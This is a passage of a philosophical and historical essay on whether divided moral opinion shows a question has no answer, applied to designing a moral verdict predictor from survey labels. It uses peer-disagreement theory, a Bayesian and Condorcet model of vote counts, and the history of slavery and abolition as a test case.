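Doris and Plakias also report an unpublished study of Chinese students and American students of European descent. Participants read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone immediately, the townspeople will riot and many will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to call this wrong. The Chinese students tended to call it right and to hold the townspeople responsible for the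 man's punishment. The two groups did not differ significantly in their answers to factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

This is better evidence than divided opinion alone, because the researchers checked for at least some of the other explanations. But the groups may still not disagree about what is permissible. Some critics suggest that Southerners may only be more willing to forgive violence, and an employer can sympathise with an applicant without thinking that he did nothing wrong. In the study of the framed man, both groups may have cared about individual liberty and peace in the town. Fitzpatrick notes that the Chinese students blamed the townspeople, and so seemed to recognise that someone had wronged the innocent man.

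Fitzpatrick's main reply draws on a psychological model of how people form such judgments, which Stich himself developed with Chandra Sripada. In this model, people automatically absorb the norms of their society without knowing it. The norms then produce fast, often emotional judgments that people may be unable to justify. For example, many people condemn consensual incest between siblings but can't name a principle that explains why it is wrong.

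Realists who expect convergence expect it only from people who use a good method of moral inquiry. Many of them favour reflective equilibrium, in which a person starts with the moral judgments she is most confident in and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she is less committed to. She also compares rival moral views and tries to fit her conclusions to her other beliefs, including scientific findings.

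Few people often try to reach reflective equilibrium. The Southern employers and the Chinese students were probably expressing norms they had absorbed, which are the starting material for reflective equilibrium rather than its results. Fitzpatrick concludes that the studies don't test whether careful inquiry would bring people to agree. Most labels used to train moral verdict predictors don't test this either, because a crowdworker who reads one sentence and clicks "wrong" probably hasn't tried to reach reflective equilibrium first.

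Stich argued in 2009 that reflective equilibrium would do little more than tidy up the norms each person inherited from their culture, so people who started with different norms would tend to end up with different moral systems. Fitzpatrick replies that real coherence is hard to achieve and could require everyone to revise their views extensively. But he admits that philosophers have not described reflective equilibrium precisely enough to tell who is right. He also cites evidence that when people reason about morality, they mostly look for support for what they already believe.

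Brian Leiter thinks that moral philosophers provide a better test. They know one another's arguments and have spent years on the questions, yet utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes an action right. Derek Parfit responded that secular moral philosophy is young and that religion constrained earlier work, so it is too soon to give up on agreement. Philosophers also disagree about what ideal conditions would be. Some think that emotion distorts moral judgment, and others think that it can help people judge well. Tersman argues that confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical are premature until philosophers settle such matters. The studies leave radical disagreement possible but don't establish it for any question that a predictor might label indeterminate.

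### Disagreement without an obvious mistake

Perhaps moral disagreement differs from scientific disagreement in another way. Two physicists who disagree about a theory can often agree on an experiment that would settle the matter, whereas opponents in a moral dispute often can't say what would settle it. Enoch considers four things that the complaint "there is no method" might mean:

| Claim | Enoch's response |
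|---|---|
| People have no way to proceed at all | False, since they draw analogies, expose inconsistencies and imagine themselves in other people's positions |
| None of their methods is justified | This needs an argument of its own, and that argument would be doing the work |
| No method is sure to convince everyone | Probably true, but people can resist a good argument because they are stubborn, confused or self-interested |
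| People don't agree on a method | This is another disagreement, and the argument was supposed to show why disagreement counts against realism |

The complaint is more troubling when both sides seem informed, intelligent and careful. Enoch compares two such disagreements. Joan and John do the same long calculation and get different results, and an observer sees no carelessness in either of them. She should still conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, because she already believes that the calculation has only one correct result. Dan and Dana disagree about whether the state should ban certain drugs, and neither has made an obvious error. A realist can likewise infer that at least one of them is mistaken. Someone who infers that neither is mistaken must already doubt that the question has a single answer.

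The comparison shows that a realist need not be moved by apparently faultless disagreement, but it is less helpful to someone who hasn't made up her mind. People believe that a calculation has one correct result partly because they have often rechecked calculations and found the mistake. They have less experience of finding the mistake in a dispute like Dan and Dana's. Enoch concedes that, for a person with no prior view, apparently faultless disagreement counts somewhat against realism. How much it counts depends on how well a realist can explain why neither party appears to have made a mistake.

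### Whether the argument defeats itself

If lasting disagreement among competent people showed that a question has no answer, many philosophical questions other than moral ones would have no answer, such as whether numbers exist outside space and time. Shafer-Landau finds this implausible. This objection, which philosophers call overgeneralisation, is not decisive, because a defender of the argument from disagreement can accept some of the wider consequences. Some able philosophers already deny that mathematical objects exist, for example.

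The argument from disagreement is harder to accept when applied to itself. Enoch points out that philosophers disagree about whether such arguments are sound, with no obvious fault on either side. If that kind of disagreement showed that a question has no answer, the question of whether the argument is sound would have no answer either, and its defenders could not consistently claim that it is.

Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, raises a similar objection to the premises of arguments from disagreement. These arguments need philosophical premises, and philosophers disagree about those as deeply as they disagree about ethics, so the premises are in doubt by the arguments' own standard. Wiggins's premise that every moral truth would command convergence seems vulnerable to this objection, because competent philosophers disagree about it. Anyone who takes such disagreement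 as a reason to reject a moral claim seems to have the same reason to reject the premise.

A defender could avoid this problem by distinguishing moral disagreement from philosophical disagreement, as Mackie tried to distinguish it from scientific disagreement. Tersman thinks whether they differ is an empirical question that is hard to resolve. He adds that disagreement might count for more when combined with other arguments, such as the argument that evolution would have given people their moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true.

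An argument that undermines itself can still have a true conclusion. The objection therefore shows that the argument from disagreement is an unreliable reason to think a moral question has no answer, but it doesn't show that abortion, meat-eating or any other disputed question has one.

### Agreement as evidence of an answer

Some realists, including Michael Smith and Michael Huemer, emphasise that moral opinions also converge. Smith's example is slavery, which people once debated intensely but is now much less controversial. If growing agreement among scientists is evidence that they are discovering something, growing agreement about slavery might be evidence that people discovered it was wrong.

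The strength of this argument depends on what else could have produced the agreement. Fitzpatrick mentions shared cultural inheritance and possible innate constraints on the norms people can learn. He also notes that opinions could converge because one culture came to dominate the others, which would not show that its views were true. Mackie's hypothesis that people approve of the practices they live by can also explain convergence, since approval of slavery should fall once few people live by it, whether or not it is wrong. This explanation would be weaker if many people had turned against slavery while their own livelihoods still depended on it.

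Realists don't have to rely on convergence. Enoch bases his realism on deliberation, arguing that people can't sincerely deliberate about what to do without assuming that there are truths about what they should do. But he admits that realism would be somewhat more plausible if agreement also supported it.

A designer should be equally careful about inferring answers from trends in label shares. If the share of people who call a practice wrong rises from 45% to 99% over a century, people may have learned something or may have started to live differently, and the rise alone doesn't show which.

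### What follows if realism is false

Even if an argument against moral realism succeeded, it would not follow that questions with divided labels are open and questions with unanimous labels are settled.

Error theorists such as Mackie hold that no moral claim is true, however many people accept it. A predictor based on their view would have to output "no true answer" for murder as well as for meat-eating, so users could not learn from that label which questions divide people.

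Relativists can give a disputed question an answer, although they disagree about how. Tersman imagines that Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric thinks it is permitted. On the crudest form of relativism, each is reporting an attitude, so both can be right. Critics object that this turns a real dispute into an apparent one. On a more sophisticated form, Jane and Eric disagree about a single claim, whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. Any one assessor must say that at most one of them is right. A relativist whose standards forbid owning people can therefore condemn slavery even in a society that approved of it.

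Harman's more restrictive relativism holds that people morally ought to do only what they would be motivated to do under suitable conditions. Enoch reports with disapproval that Harman concluded nobody can truly say Hitler ought to have acted differently. On this view, it might also be untrue that a sufficiently callous slave-owner ought to free his slaves, but that would be because of his own motives, whatever a poll of his neighbours showed.

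Relativists have most reason to care about a split in opinion if they think a society's standards are whatever most of its members accept. An evenly divided society might then have no standard on the question, and so no definite answer to it. But a society's standards can differ from its members' answers to a poll, and principles that both sides share may favour one side's answer. If the split is between two communities with different standards, the question may have a clear answer in each.

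For expressivists, a moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes. If Jane opposes eating meat and Eric doesn't, Jane doesn't need to stop opposing it when she learns that half the population agrees with Eric. An expressivist can condemn slavery in a room full of people who defend it. If she called a moral question open, she would probably be expressing her own indecision, and a population can split 50 to 50 without anyone being undecided.

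## How far a split should lower confidence in an answer

Suppose slavery was wrong in 1790 whatever anyone thought about it. An abolitionist in the invented London sample, where 55 people in 100 disagreed with her, might still have wondered whether she was mistaken. She could be sure that the question had an answer but doubt that she knew it. A designer who has stopped inferring from a split that there is no answer might instead draw the weaker conclusion that nobody knows the answer, and have the predictor output "nobody knows".

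The philosopher Sarah McGrath defended an inference of this kind in 2008. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that a belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and the believer has no better reason to suspect that person of a mistake than to suspect herself. McGrath applied this principle to hotly contested issues such as capital punishment and meat-eating, although some studies have since found clear majorities in several of these debates.

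Public controversy alone does not meet McGrath's condition. Many people reject evolution, but biologists overwhelmingly accept it, so someone who sides with the biologists has a reason to think that the others are in error. McGrath argued that nobody can identify the experts on moral questions in the same way. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) explains that her main reason is the lack of an "independent check", itself free of controversy, on who gets moral questions right. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the rain that fell, but there is no comparable way to check moral judgments.

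McGrath's conclusion is about knowledge, but a belief that falls short of knowledge can still deserve a good deal of confidence. How much it deserves is the subject of a wider debate about disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally well placed to answer a question.

### Conciliationism and the steadfast reply

*Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova 2014) describes two friends who split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each of them owes $43, and the other gets $49. In past disagreements, they have been right equally often. Nearly every philosopher in the debate thinks that both friends should now be less confident. Conciliationists conclude more generally that a person who learns that a peer disagrees with her should lower her confidence, sometimes until she has no view either way.

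Vavova takes her definition of a peer from Adam Elga. One person counts another as a peer on a question if she thinks they would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed about it. She has to estimate this without using the disputed belief or her reasons for it, a restriction philosophers call Independence. Without this restriction, the friend who got $43 could argue that the answer is $43, so the other friend must have made a mistake this time. An amateur could dismiss a roomful of experts in the same way.

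The distribution of opinion matters too. Vavova thinks that if 100 peers divide evenly, each should move towards suspending judgment, but if they divide 70 to 30, the majority may stay more confident. She can base confidence on how many people hold each view only because she has stipulated that all 100 are peers, which no survey of moral opinion establishes.

Defenders of steadfastness hold that a person may sometimes keep her confidence when a peer disagrees. An abolitionist's arguments against slavery do not get worse when she meets an opponent. Kieran Setiya imagines a stranger who is sensible about everything except ethics. He thinks, for example, that people should be utterly selfish. Conciliationism seems to require anyone who meets him to start doubting that selfishness is wrong. Setiya responds that we should condemn such people rather than defer to them.

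Conciliationists can reply that good evidence sometimes loses its force. A person looking at a red wall should become less sure of its colour if she gets strong evidence of trick lighting, even if that evidence is misleading. Vavova also points out that if we reject Independence, someone who may use the disputed reasoning to dismiss a peer may also use it to dismiss a person she knows to be more reliable than herself. Setiya's stranger is a counterexample only if he is a peer, and Vavova sees no reason to think he is.

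Another objection is that conciliationism defeats itself. Able, well-informed philosophers reject it, so a conciliationist who follows her own rule should lose confidence in it. Like the similar objection to arguments from disagreement, this doesn't settle whether the view is true. It doesn't restore the abolitionist's confidence either. Suppose her credence that slavery is wrong should be 0.99 if steadfastness is correct and 0.5 if conciliationism is. If she can't decide between the two views, averaging gives about 0.75. A conciliationist could exempt her rule from itself, but she would have to explain why disputes about disagreement should be treated differently from other disputes.

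### Why only limited scepticism follows

Vavova accepts conciliationism but denies that it leads to general moral scepticism. Some apparently moral disagreements are factual, as when people disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters murder. Others are moral but not between peers. Independence seems to make dissent harder to dismiss, but it also limits the evidence anyone can have that a dissenter is a peer.

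Suppose a woman who thinks abortion is permissible meets three people who think it is wrong. The first agrees with her about every other moral question, the second is a political opponent who disagrees with her about many of them, and the third is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with her about all of them. Once she sets aside everything in dispute, she has plenty of evidence that the first person judges moral questions well, less that the second does, and almost none that the third does. Vavova concludes that the first person's dissent should trouble her most and the sociopath's least.

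Vavova thinks the woman can disregard the sociopath without evidence that she is more reliable than he is. If someone disagreed with the woman about everything, including whether snow is white, she would have no undisputed beliefs left to use as evidence that she was the more reliable. Requiring such evidence would then force her to give up all her beliefs. Vavova therefore requires a person to revise her belief only when she has good independent reason to think the dissenter is at least as reliable as she is.

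Some moral disagreements meet this standard, such as those between like-minded friends about euthanasia or between leading philosophers about what makes actions right. Vavova accepts that both sides should suspend judgment in these cases. She doesn't find this absurd, because the evidence is unclear and people's personal stakes can bias them, so a modest person would already have been unsure. The doubt doesn't extend to claims that almost everyone accepts, such as that pain is bad.

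This is a convincing account of why conciliationism is less destructive than it looks, but it helps less in a deep dispute. Two people have to concede less to each other when they agree about less, so a planter whose moral views were alien enough could disregard an abolitionist as freely as she disregards him. Vavova accepts this symmetry. Conciliationism can't settle their dispute, and each must go back to the reasons for and against slavery.

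When conciliationism does require doubt, it limits what people are justified in believing now, but they might still find the answer later. A predictor that relied on conciliationism could at most report that the people sampled don't know the answer. It would have no basis for calling the question indeterminate.

### Whether a slaveholder was an abolitionist's peer

A slaveholder of 1790 was less alien than the sociopath, since he and the abolitionist would probably both have condemned theft, perjury and the enslavement of their own mothers. McGrath treats such shared moral beliefs as evidence that people who disagree about abortion are peers, and they seem to be evidence that the slaveholder is the abolitionist's peer too. The abolitionist needs a reason to rate him lower, and Independence rules out the obvious one, that he approves of slavery.

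In *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, Killoren (2010) looks for another reason and struggles to find one. A slaveholder who thinks it wrong to enslave his own mother but permissible to enslave someone else's may be unable to name a relevant difference. Killoren doesn't consider this inconsistent. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save the five, and they can't name the difference either.

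Ignorance is a more promising reason, but Killoren points out that people in slave societies could see that enslaved people spoke, married and suffered, and had witnessed cruelties that a modern reader can only imagine. Sherman replies that Killoren overlooks how much misinformation about race supported slavery. Killoren also considers comparing the two sides' opinions on unrelated moral questions. Disagreement there too would suggest that somebody was unreliable without showing who.

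Financial interest is a better reason to discount a slaveholder's opinion about slavery. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argued that McGrath's key premise lacks adequate support and is probably false. Sherman recounts that McGrath, under pressure from King, conceded that abolitionists had good reason to think that financial interests in the slave trade had skewed their opponents' judgment. This reason doesn't presuppose that slavery is wrong. Self-interest distorts opinions that can be checked, such as a dealer's opinion of the horse he is selling, so a person with no view about slavery could expect it to distort a slaveholder's. The abolitionist can therefore deny that the slaveholder is her peer on this question, even if he is her peer on most others.

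Sherman proposes three conditions for claiming an advantage of this sort. Most people with an opinion on the matter must agree that it is an advantage, those who lack it would probably have to admit as much if they thought about it, and there must be a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed that they lack it. Having no money at stake seems to meet all three, since even the slaveholder would distrust the horse dealer, and people are poor at noticing their own bias.

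But self-interest alone can't settle whose opinion is reliable. Enslaved people had a greater stake in the question than anyone, so a rule that discounted every interested party would discard their testimony along with the slaveholders', even though they knew most about what slavery was like. The argument also doesn't apply to a village schoolmaster who approved of slavery but had no money in it. The abolitionist would need another reason to discount his opinion, and if she had none, a conciliationist would expect her to give it weight.

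McGrath doubts that anyone can point to a current controversy in which one side so clearly depends on bias, bad arguments or false information. Sherman offers same-sex marriage and the equality of women and men as examples. He admits that many people who share his views on both are also biased or misinformed, but he thinks what matters is how opinion divides among those who are neither, however few they are. That seems correct, though his claim that most of them agree with him rests partly on his own impressions.

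### What a count of verdicts is worth

Sherman also describes what would follow if everyone's opinion counted equally. In a 2014 Gallup poll, Americans were closely divided on abortion, while a large majority said human cloning was wrong. A person going by that poll would have to suspend judgment about abortion and become highly confident that human cloning is wrong. A simple model shows how the calculation works and how much it depends on assumptions about the respondents.

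Start with even odds that an act is wrong, and ask n people for a verdict. Suppose that each has a probability c of being right, and that their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. If the act is wrong, a person says "wrong" with probability c. If it is not wrong, she says "wrong" with probability 1 − c. By Bayes' theorem, each verdict of "wrong" multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by c/(1 − c), and each verdict of "not wrong" divides them by the same amount. If k people say "wrong" and n − k say "not wrong", the odds become

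(c/(1 − c))^(k − (n − k)) = (c/(1 − c))^(2k − n).

With c = 0.6 and 55 verdicts of "wrong" in 100, the odds that the act is wrong are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. That is a credence of 0.98, far above the label share of 0.55. On these assumptions, a nearly even split is strong evidence that the act is wrong.

The exponent is the number of people in the majority minus the number in the minority, so 10 unanimous judges would produce the same odds as a majority of 55 in 100 or 505 in 1,000. If two equally reliable people disagree, the exponent is 0 and the odds stay even, which is also the conciliationist's result for two peers. In the invented sample of 1790, 45 people in 100 called slave-owning wrong. If everyone in that sample is counted as equally reliable, the formula gives odds of 58 to 1 that slave-owning was *not* wrong.

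The odds are also very sensitive to c. For the same 55 verdicts in 100, the odds are about 1.5 to 1 that the act is wrong if c is 0.51, and about 4,800 to 1 if c is 0.7. If c is 0.4, the odds are 58 to 1 that the act is not wrong.

### An even split that is not evenly informative

Suppose that 100 people split 50 to 50 on whether a practice is wrong, and half of them profit from it. Of the 50 who don't profit, 35 call it wrong and 15 don't. Among the 50 who do, the numbers are reversed. If c is 0.7 for everybody, the two groups cancel out and the odds stay even.

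Suppose instead that c is 0.7 for the disinterested people and 0.5 for the beneficiaries. Since 0.5/0.5 is 1, the beneficiaries' verdicts leave the odds unchanged. Only the disinterested people count toward the exponent, which is 35 − 15 = 20, so the odds that the practice is wrong are about 23 million to 1.

The beneficiaries have a c of 0.5 if each has a 70% chance of saying "not wrong" whether or not the practice is wrong. Averaged over the two possibilities, they are right half the time, and their verdicts carry no information because the same verdicts were equally likely either way. A fixed 70% chance is more realistic than a coin toss, which would probably divide them about 25 to 25. Killoren gives an extreme example of uninformative verdicts, in which a disease kills everyone in a tribe who objects to slavery. A visitor finds that all the survivors approve of it, but she would have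 found the same if 99% of the tribe had objected before the disease struck.

The figure of 23 million to 1 is not credible, because it assumes that the 50 disinterested people made their errors independently. Suppose that they belong to four congregations and repeat what their ministers preach. Three ministers, with 35 listeners between them, preach that the practice is wrong, and the fourth, with 15 listeners, preaches that it is not. That leaves only four independent verdicts, split 3 to 1. If each minister has a 70% chance of being right, the exponent is 2, the odds are about 5.4 to 1 and the credence is 0.84.

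A defender of the practice could reverse the assumptions about reliability by claiming that the beneficiaries know the practice first-hand, while the others are repeating fashionable opinions they would hold whether or not the practice was wrong. The same 100 verdicts would then support the opposite conclusion.

| Assumption | Exponent | Odds that the practice is wrong | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
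| Everyone is equally reliable (c = 0.7) | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Only the disinterested are informative, with independent errors | 20 | 23 million to 1 | Above 0.9999999 |
| Only the disinterested are informative, with shared influences | 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 0.84 |
| Only the beneficiaries are informative, with independent errors | −20 | 1 to 23 million | Below 0.0000001 |
| Only the beneficiaries are informative, with shared influences | −2 | 1 to 5.4 | 0.16 |

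The label share is 50% in every row, and nobody could tell from it who was reliable or who had copied whom. The defender's assumptions may be much less plausible than the abolitionist's, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from something other than the label count.

### The limits of Condorcet's jury theorem

The formula is closely related to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each member of a jury has the same chance c of reaching the right verdict, that c is above one half and that the jurors' errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right then approaches 100% as the jury grows. With c = 0.6, it is about 75% for 11 jurors and 98% for 101. If c is below one half, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the jury grows. With c = 0.4, a majority of 101 jurors is right only about 2% of the time.

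Even a large survey may not find the moral truth, partly because nobody knows c, the reliability of the people surveyed. A researcher can measure a doctor's reliability by comparing the doctor's diagnoses with what turned out to be wrong with the patients. Measuring a moral judge's reliability would take an answer key, which is the independent check that McGrath says is missing. Killoren finds no good reason to think that moral intuition does no better than a coin toss, but he acknowledges that this is not yet a reason to think that it does better. Reliability may also vary by topic. People who are usually right about lying and theft could be wrong more often than not about a group they have grown up despising.

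Independence is even harder to defend. If 10,000 people each had a 60% chance of being right and erred independently, the share calling an act "wrong" would almost certainly be within two percentage points of 60% if the act was wrong, or of 40% if it was not. A share of 55% would therefore show that the assumptions were false, but the formula would still turn it into 177-digit odds that the act was wrong.

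Lowering c to 0.55 would fit the share but would not show whether the act is wrong. We would expect a 55% share if the act is wrong and people are right about such acts 55% of the time, but also if the act is not wrong and they are right 45% of the time. Surveying more people would not help us choose between these explanations. People also learn their moral views from the same parents, schools, newspapers and religions, so a larger survey may mostly record the same few influences more often.

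The way researchers select people can distort the count too. Killoren imagines an experimenter who picks ten people who find slavery acceptable from a crowd of 10,000 peers. The experimenter could have found those ten even if 99.9% of the crowd thought slavery wrong, so meeting them gives little reason for doubt. A researcher who recruits 50 supporters and 50 opponents of a practice to get a balanced panel has likewise created the even split herself.

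Killoren also uses selection to argue that a person may trust her own intuitions over her peers', because nobody selected hers for her to find. He accepts that a defender of slavery could make the same argument for the defender's intuitions. A designer can't use this argument to choose between the two sides, because both can make it equally well.

Finally, the theorem assumes that one of the two verdicts is correct. Error theorists reject this for every moral question, and a relativist would have to specify whose standards determine the correct verdict for c to mean anything. Even for a realist, an indeterminate question has no correct verdict. If there is no exact age at which it stops being wrong to leave a child alone for an evening, a majority in a survey of a million parents could still choose ten, and the formula would convert that majority into near certainty.

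## Slavery as a test case

The London sample of 1790 is invented, but people at the time did disagree about slavery. No one polled a representative sample of Britons or Americans about slavery while it was legal in their countries, so the evidence of how opinion divided comes from treatises, sermons, petitions, parliamentary votes and the testimony of former slaves.

### The arguments on each side

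In the first book of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. He thought such people could follow reasoning but could not reason well enough to direct their own lives, and so were better off with a master. He also reported the opposing view, that slavery exists only by convention and is unjust because it rests on force. He conceded that this view was partly right, since captives taken in war might not be natural slaves. The rhetorician Alcidamas had already declared that nature has made nobody a slave.

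Christian defenders of slavery relied on scripture. In Leviticus, God permits the Israelites to buy slaves from neighbouring nations, and the letter to the Ephesians tells slaves to obey their masters. Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister in Virginia, based a long defence of slavery on such passages in the 1840s. His opponents could also cite the Bible, since Exodus prescribes death for anyone who steals a man and sells him.

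Four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote one of the earliest American protests against slavery in 1688. They reminded their fellow Quakers how much sailors feared capture and sale by the Turks, and asked how enslaving Africans was any better. They also asked whether enslaved people did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as their masters had to keep them enslaved. The local meeting found the matter too weighty and sent the paper to a higher meeting, which sent it to the yearly meeting, which declined to give "a Positive Judgment in the Case". That response is about the closest parallel in this history to a predictor that outputs "this is an open question". Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776, and the argument that eventually prevailed among them was much the same as the one in the 1688 protest.

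Liverpool merchants and West Indian planters also defended the slave trade by claiming that it made Britain rich and trained sailors for its navy. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson answered the second claim with ships' muster rolls, which showed that sailors in the trade died at a high rate. The two sides also disagreed about what happened on board. Robert Norris, a Liverpool slave trader, told a government inquiry that crews perfumed the captives' quarters and encouraged singing and dancing. Other witnesses said that crews whipped chained people to make them dance. Britons therefore disagreed about the trade partly because they disagreed about the facts. A Londoner who believed Norris might have called the trade acceptable because of a false belief that better information would have corrected.

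Better information would not have moved John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator who enslaved people on his plantation. In February 1837 he told the US Senate that slavery was "a positive good". Many earlier Southern politicians had called it a necessary evil, and William Rives of Virginia still called it an evil in the same debate. Calhoun argued that in every wealthy society one part of the population lives on the labour of another. He added that an old or sick slave, cared for by the owner's family, fared better than a pauper in a European poorhouse. Even if that was true of some people, it did not answer the Germantown Quakers' objection, because nobody could sell the pauper's children.

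Calhoun was arguing that the Senate should refuse petitions against slavery, because receiving them would concede that slavery was a fit subject for debate. In 1792, by contrast, defenders of the British slave trade benefited from having it treated as an open question. After the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, the House of Lords put off a decision by calling for more evidence, and the trade continued for another 15 years.

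### Petitions and votes

Petitions and votes are the closest thing to data on how British opinion divided. The Commons received more than 100 petitions against the slave trade in 1788 and 519 in 1792. Historians estimate that the 1792 petitions had about 390,000 signatures, in a country of roughly ten million people. Organisers generally collected only men's names, so perhaps one adult man in seven signed.

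The proportion who signed, one in seven, is not a reliable measure of how many people would have labeled slavery wrong. The other six may have supported the trade, had no view, never seen a petition or been afraid to sign one. The petitions also concerned the trade, and a signatory could want to stop ships from carrying captives across the Atlantic without wanting to free the people already enslaved in the Caribbean.

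The votes in the House of Commons have a known denominator.

| Motion | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish the slave trade (April 1791) | 88 | 163 | 35% |
| Abolish it gradually (April 1792) | 230 | 85 | 73% |
| Abolish it, second reading of the bill (February 1807) | 283 | 16 | 95% |

A predictor trained on these votes would show moral opinion reversing within 16 years, which is hard to believe. An MP in 1791 could think the trade wrong and still vote to keep it because he feared the cost or expected France to take it over. By 1807 the government supported abolition, and an Act passed in 1806 had already stopped a large part of the trade. Fewer than half of the members voted in either year. The votes were decisions about a law, and moral judgment was only one influence on them.

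Parliament abolished slavery itself in most of the empire in 1833. The Act covered about 800,000 people, most of whom had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. It gave the owners £20 million in compensation and the people they had enslaved nothing. Parliament thus agreed that slavery should end but treated the owners as the ones whose losses should be made good. A predictor that output "it's wrong" for 1833 would have been accurate, but it would have hidden a second moral question about who owed what to whom, and the majority's answer to that question now looks very bad.

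### Counting the enslaved

Everyone who voted in Parliament was free, and so were nearly all the people who signed the British petitions. The 1860 US census gives an idea of how much leaving out enslaved people can matter. In the 15 states where slavery was legal, 3,950,511 of the 12,240,293 people recorded, or 32%, were enslaved. In South Carolina, 402,406 of 703,708 people were enslaved, or 57%.

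Let a be the share of free people who would have called slavery wrong and b the share of enslaved people who would have done so. The label share for everyone in the slave states is then

0.68a + 0.32b,

and for everyone in South Carolina it is 0.43a + 0.57b. These weights include children, so they only approximate the adult population. Suppose that a was 10% and b was 95%, both of which are guesses. A survey of free people alone would find that 10% called slavery wrong. A survey of everyone would find 37% in the slave states as a whole and 59% in South Carolina, where the supposed consensus in favour of slavery would have been a minority view.

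The census did affect politics in one way. Under the Constitution, three fifths of the enslaved population counted toward a state's seats in the House of Representatives. This gave the slave states more seats, and free voters chose who filled them.

There is plenty of evidence that b was high. In January 1777, Prince Hall and other black men in Massachusetts petitioned the legislature on behalf of people enslaved there, arguing that they had a natural right to freedom. Mary Prince, who was born into slavery in Bermuda, published her account of it in London in 1831. She responded to the claim that slaves were happy and did not want to be free by saying, "I never heard a slave say so."

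Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, told the story in 1845 of an enslaved man who met a stranger on the road. The stranger asked who his master was and whether the master treated him well, and the man said he did not. The stranger was his master, who owned so many people that they did not all know him by sight. A few weeks later the man was sold to a trader from Georgia. Douglass explained that enslaved people therefore almost always told strangers they were content, and a pollster might often have heard the same answer. Even a survey that included enslaved people would have needed to protect them before anyone could trust their answers.

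Revolts are harder to fake. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in August 1791, and by 1804 they had ended both slavery and French rule and founded Haiti. Tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rebelled at Christmas 1831, less than two years before Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives such resistance a large part in her explanation of abolition. A revolt shows that people rejected their own enslavement, but not necessarily that they thought all slavery was wrong. The Maroons of Jamaica, communities descended largely from people who had escaped slavery, agreed in a 1739 treaty to return new runaways to the planters. If the survey had asked about slavery in general, 95% might be too high.

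Including the enslaved corrects an obvious fault in the sample, but the label share still doesn't measure right and wrong. Only 1,798 of Delaware's 112,216 inhabitants were enslaved in 1860. On the same guesses, including them would raise the share who called slavery wrong from 10% to just 11%, though slavery was no less wrong in Delaware than in South Carolina. The testimony of enslaved people is important because they knew what slavery was like, and it would have been just as important if there had been only a hundred of them.

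### What a predictor would have output

The table below estimates what a moral verdict predictor would have output about slave-owning for different groups. The shares are guesses informed by the history above, and no one has measured them. The last column uses the rule from the earlier example, which labels any share between 40% and 60% "contested".

| People asked | Distribution: share who say "wrong" | Majority output | Output with a "contested" band |
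|---|---|---|---|
| Free Athenians, about 330 BC | 3% | It's not wrong | It's not wrong |
| Quakers around Philadelphia, 1688 | 20% | It's not wrong | It's not wrong |
| Free Londoners, 1790 | 45% | It's not wrong | Contested |
| Free Britons, 1833 | 80% | It's wrong | It's wrong |
| Free people in the slave states, 1860 | 10% | It's not wrong | It's not wrong |
| Everyone in the slave states, 1860 | 37% | It's not wrong | It's not wrong |
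| Everyone in South Carolina, 1860 | 59% | It's wrong | Contested |
| Britons today | 99% | It's wrong | It's wrong |

The predictor outputs "contested" in only two rows. In four others, it outputs "it's not wrong" under either rule, which is a worse mistake than false balance. An abolitionist in Charleston would have welcomed a verdict of "contested" as an improvement. False balance is the main danger only after opponents have won over a large minority and before they have won the public argument. Fixing only false balance would leave the predictor's confident errors in place.

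The order of the rows also doesn't support the idea that a split is halfway to agreement. Free people in the slave states of 1860 were probably less willing to call slavery wrong than their grandparents had been, since Calhoun's view of slavery as a "positive good" had replaced the view that it was a "necessary evil". Someone who saw only a 30% share in Virginia in 1800 could not have known whether it would rise or fall.

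The details of the reconstruction are uncertain. If 38% of free Londoners opposed slave-owning in 1790 instead of 45%, the verdict would change from "contested" to "it's not wrong", and the surviving evidence is too imprecise to show which figure is right.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers might hope to replace such guesses with a language model trained on the writing of the period. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Another is Ranke-4B, a family of models from economic historians in Zurich, trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 (*A Language Model from 1913*). *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, claims that such models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments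 of a period more reliably than modern models prompted to do so, but gives no test results for this.

All these cutoffs fall long after abolition, which came in 1833 in most of the British Empire, in 1865 in the United States and in 1888 in Brazil. If Talkie condemned slavery, that would show only that it was trained on what people wrote after slavery's defenders had lost, not what a model could have concluded from the writing available in 1790.

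A training cutoff also doesn't place a model at a particular date. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports asking 100 instances of Talkie what year it was, with a median answer of around 1860. One reply named Buchanan as the US president and Lincoln as his expected successor, which would put it a few years before American abolition, while others named Herbert Hoover. A model's answer to a question about slavery could therefore draw on text from before or after the Civil War.

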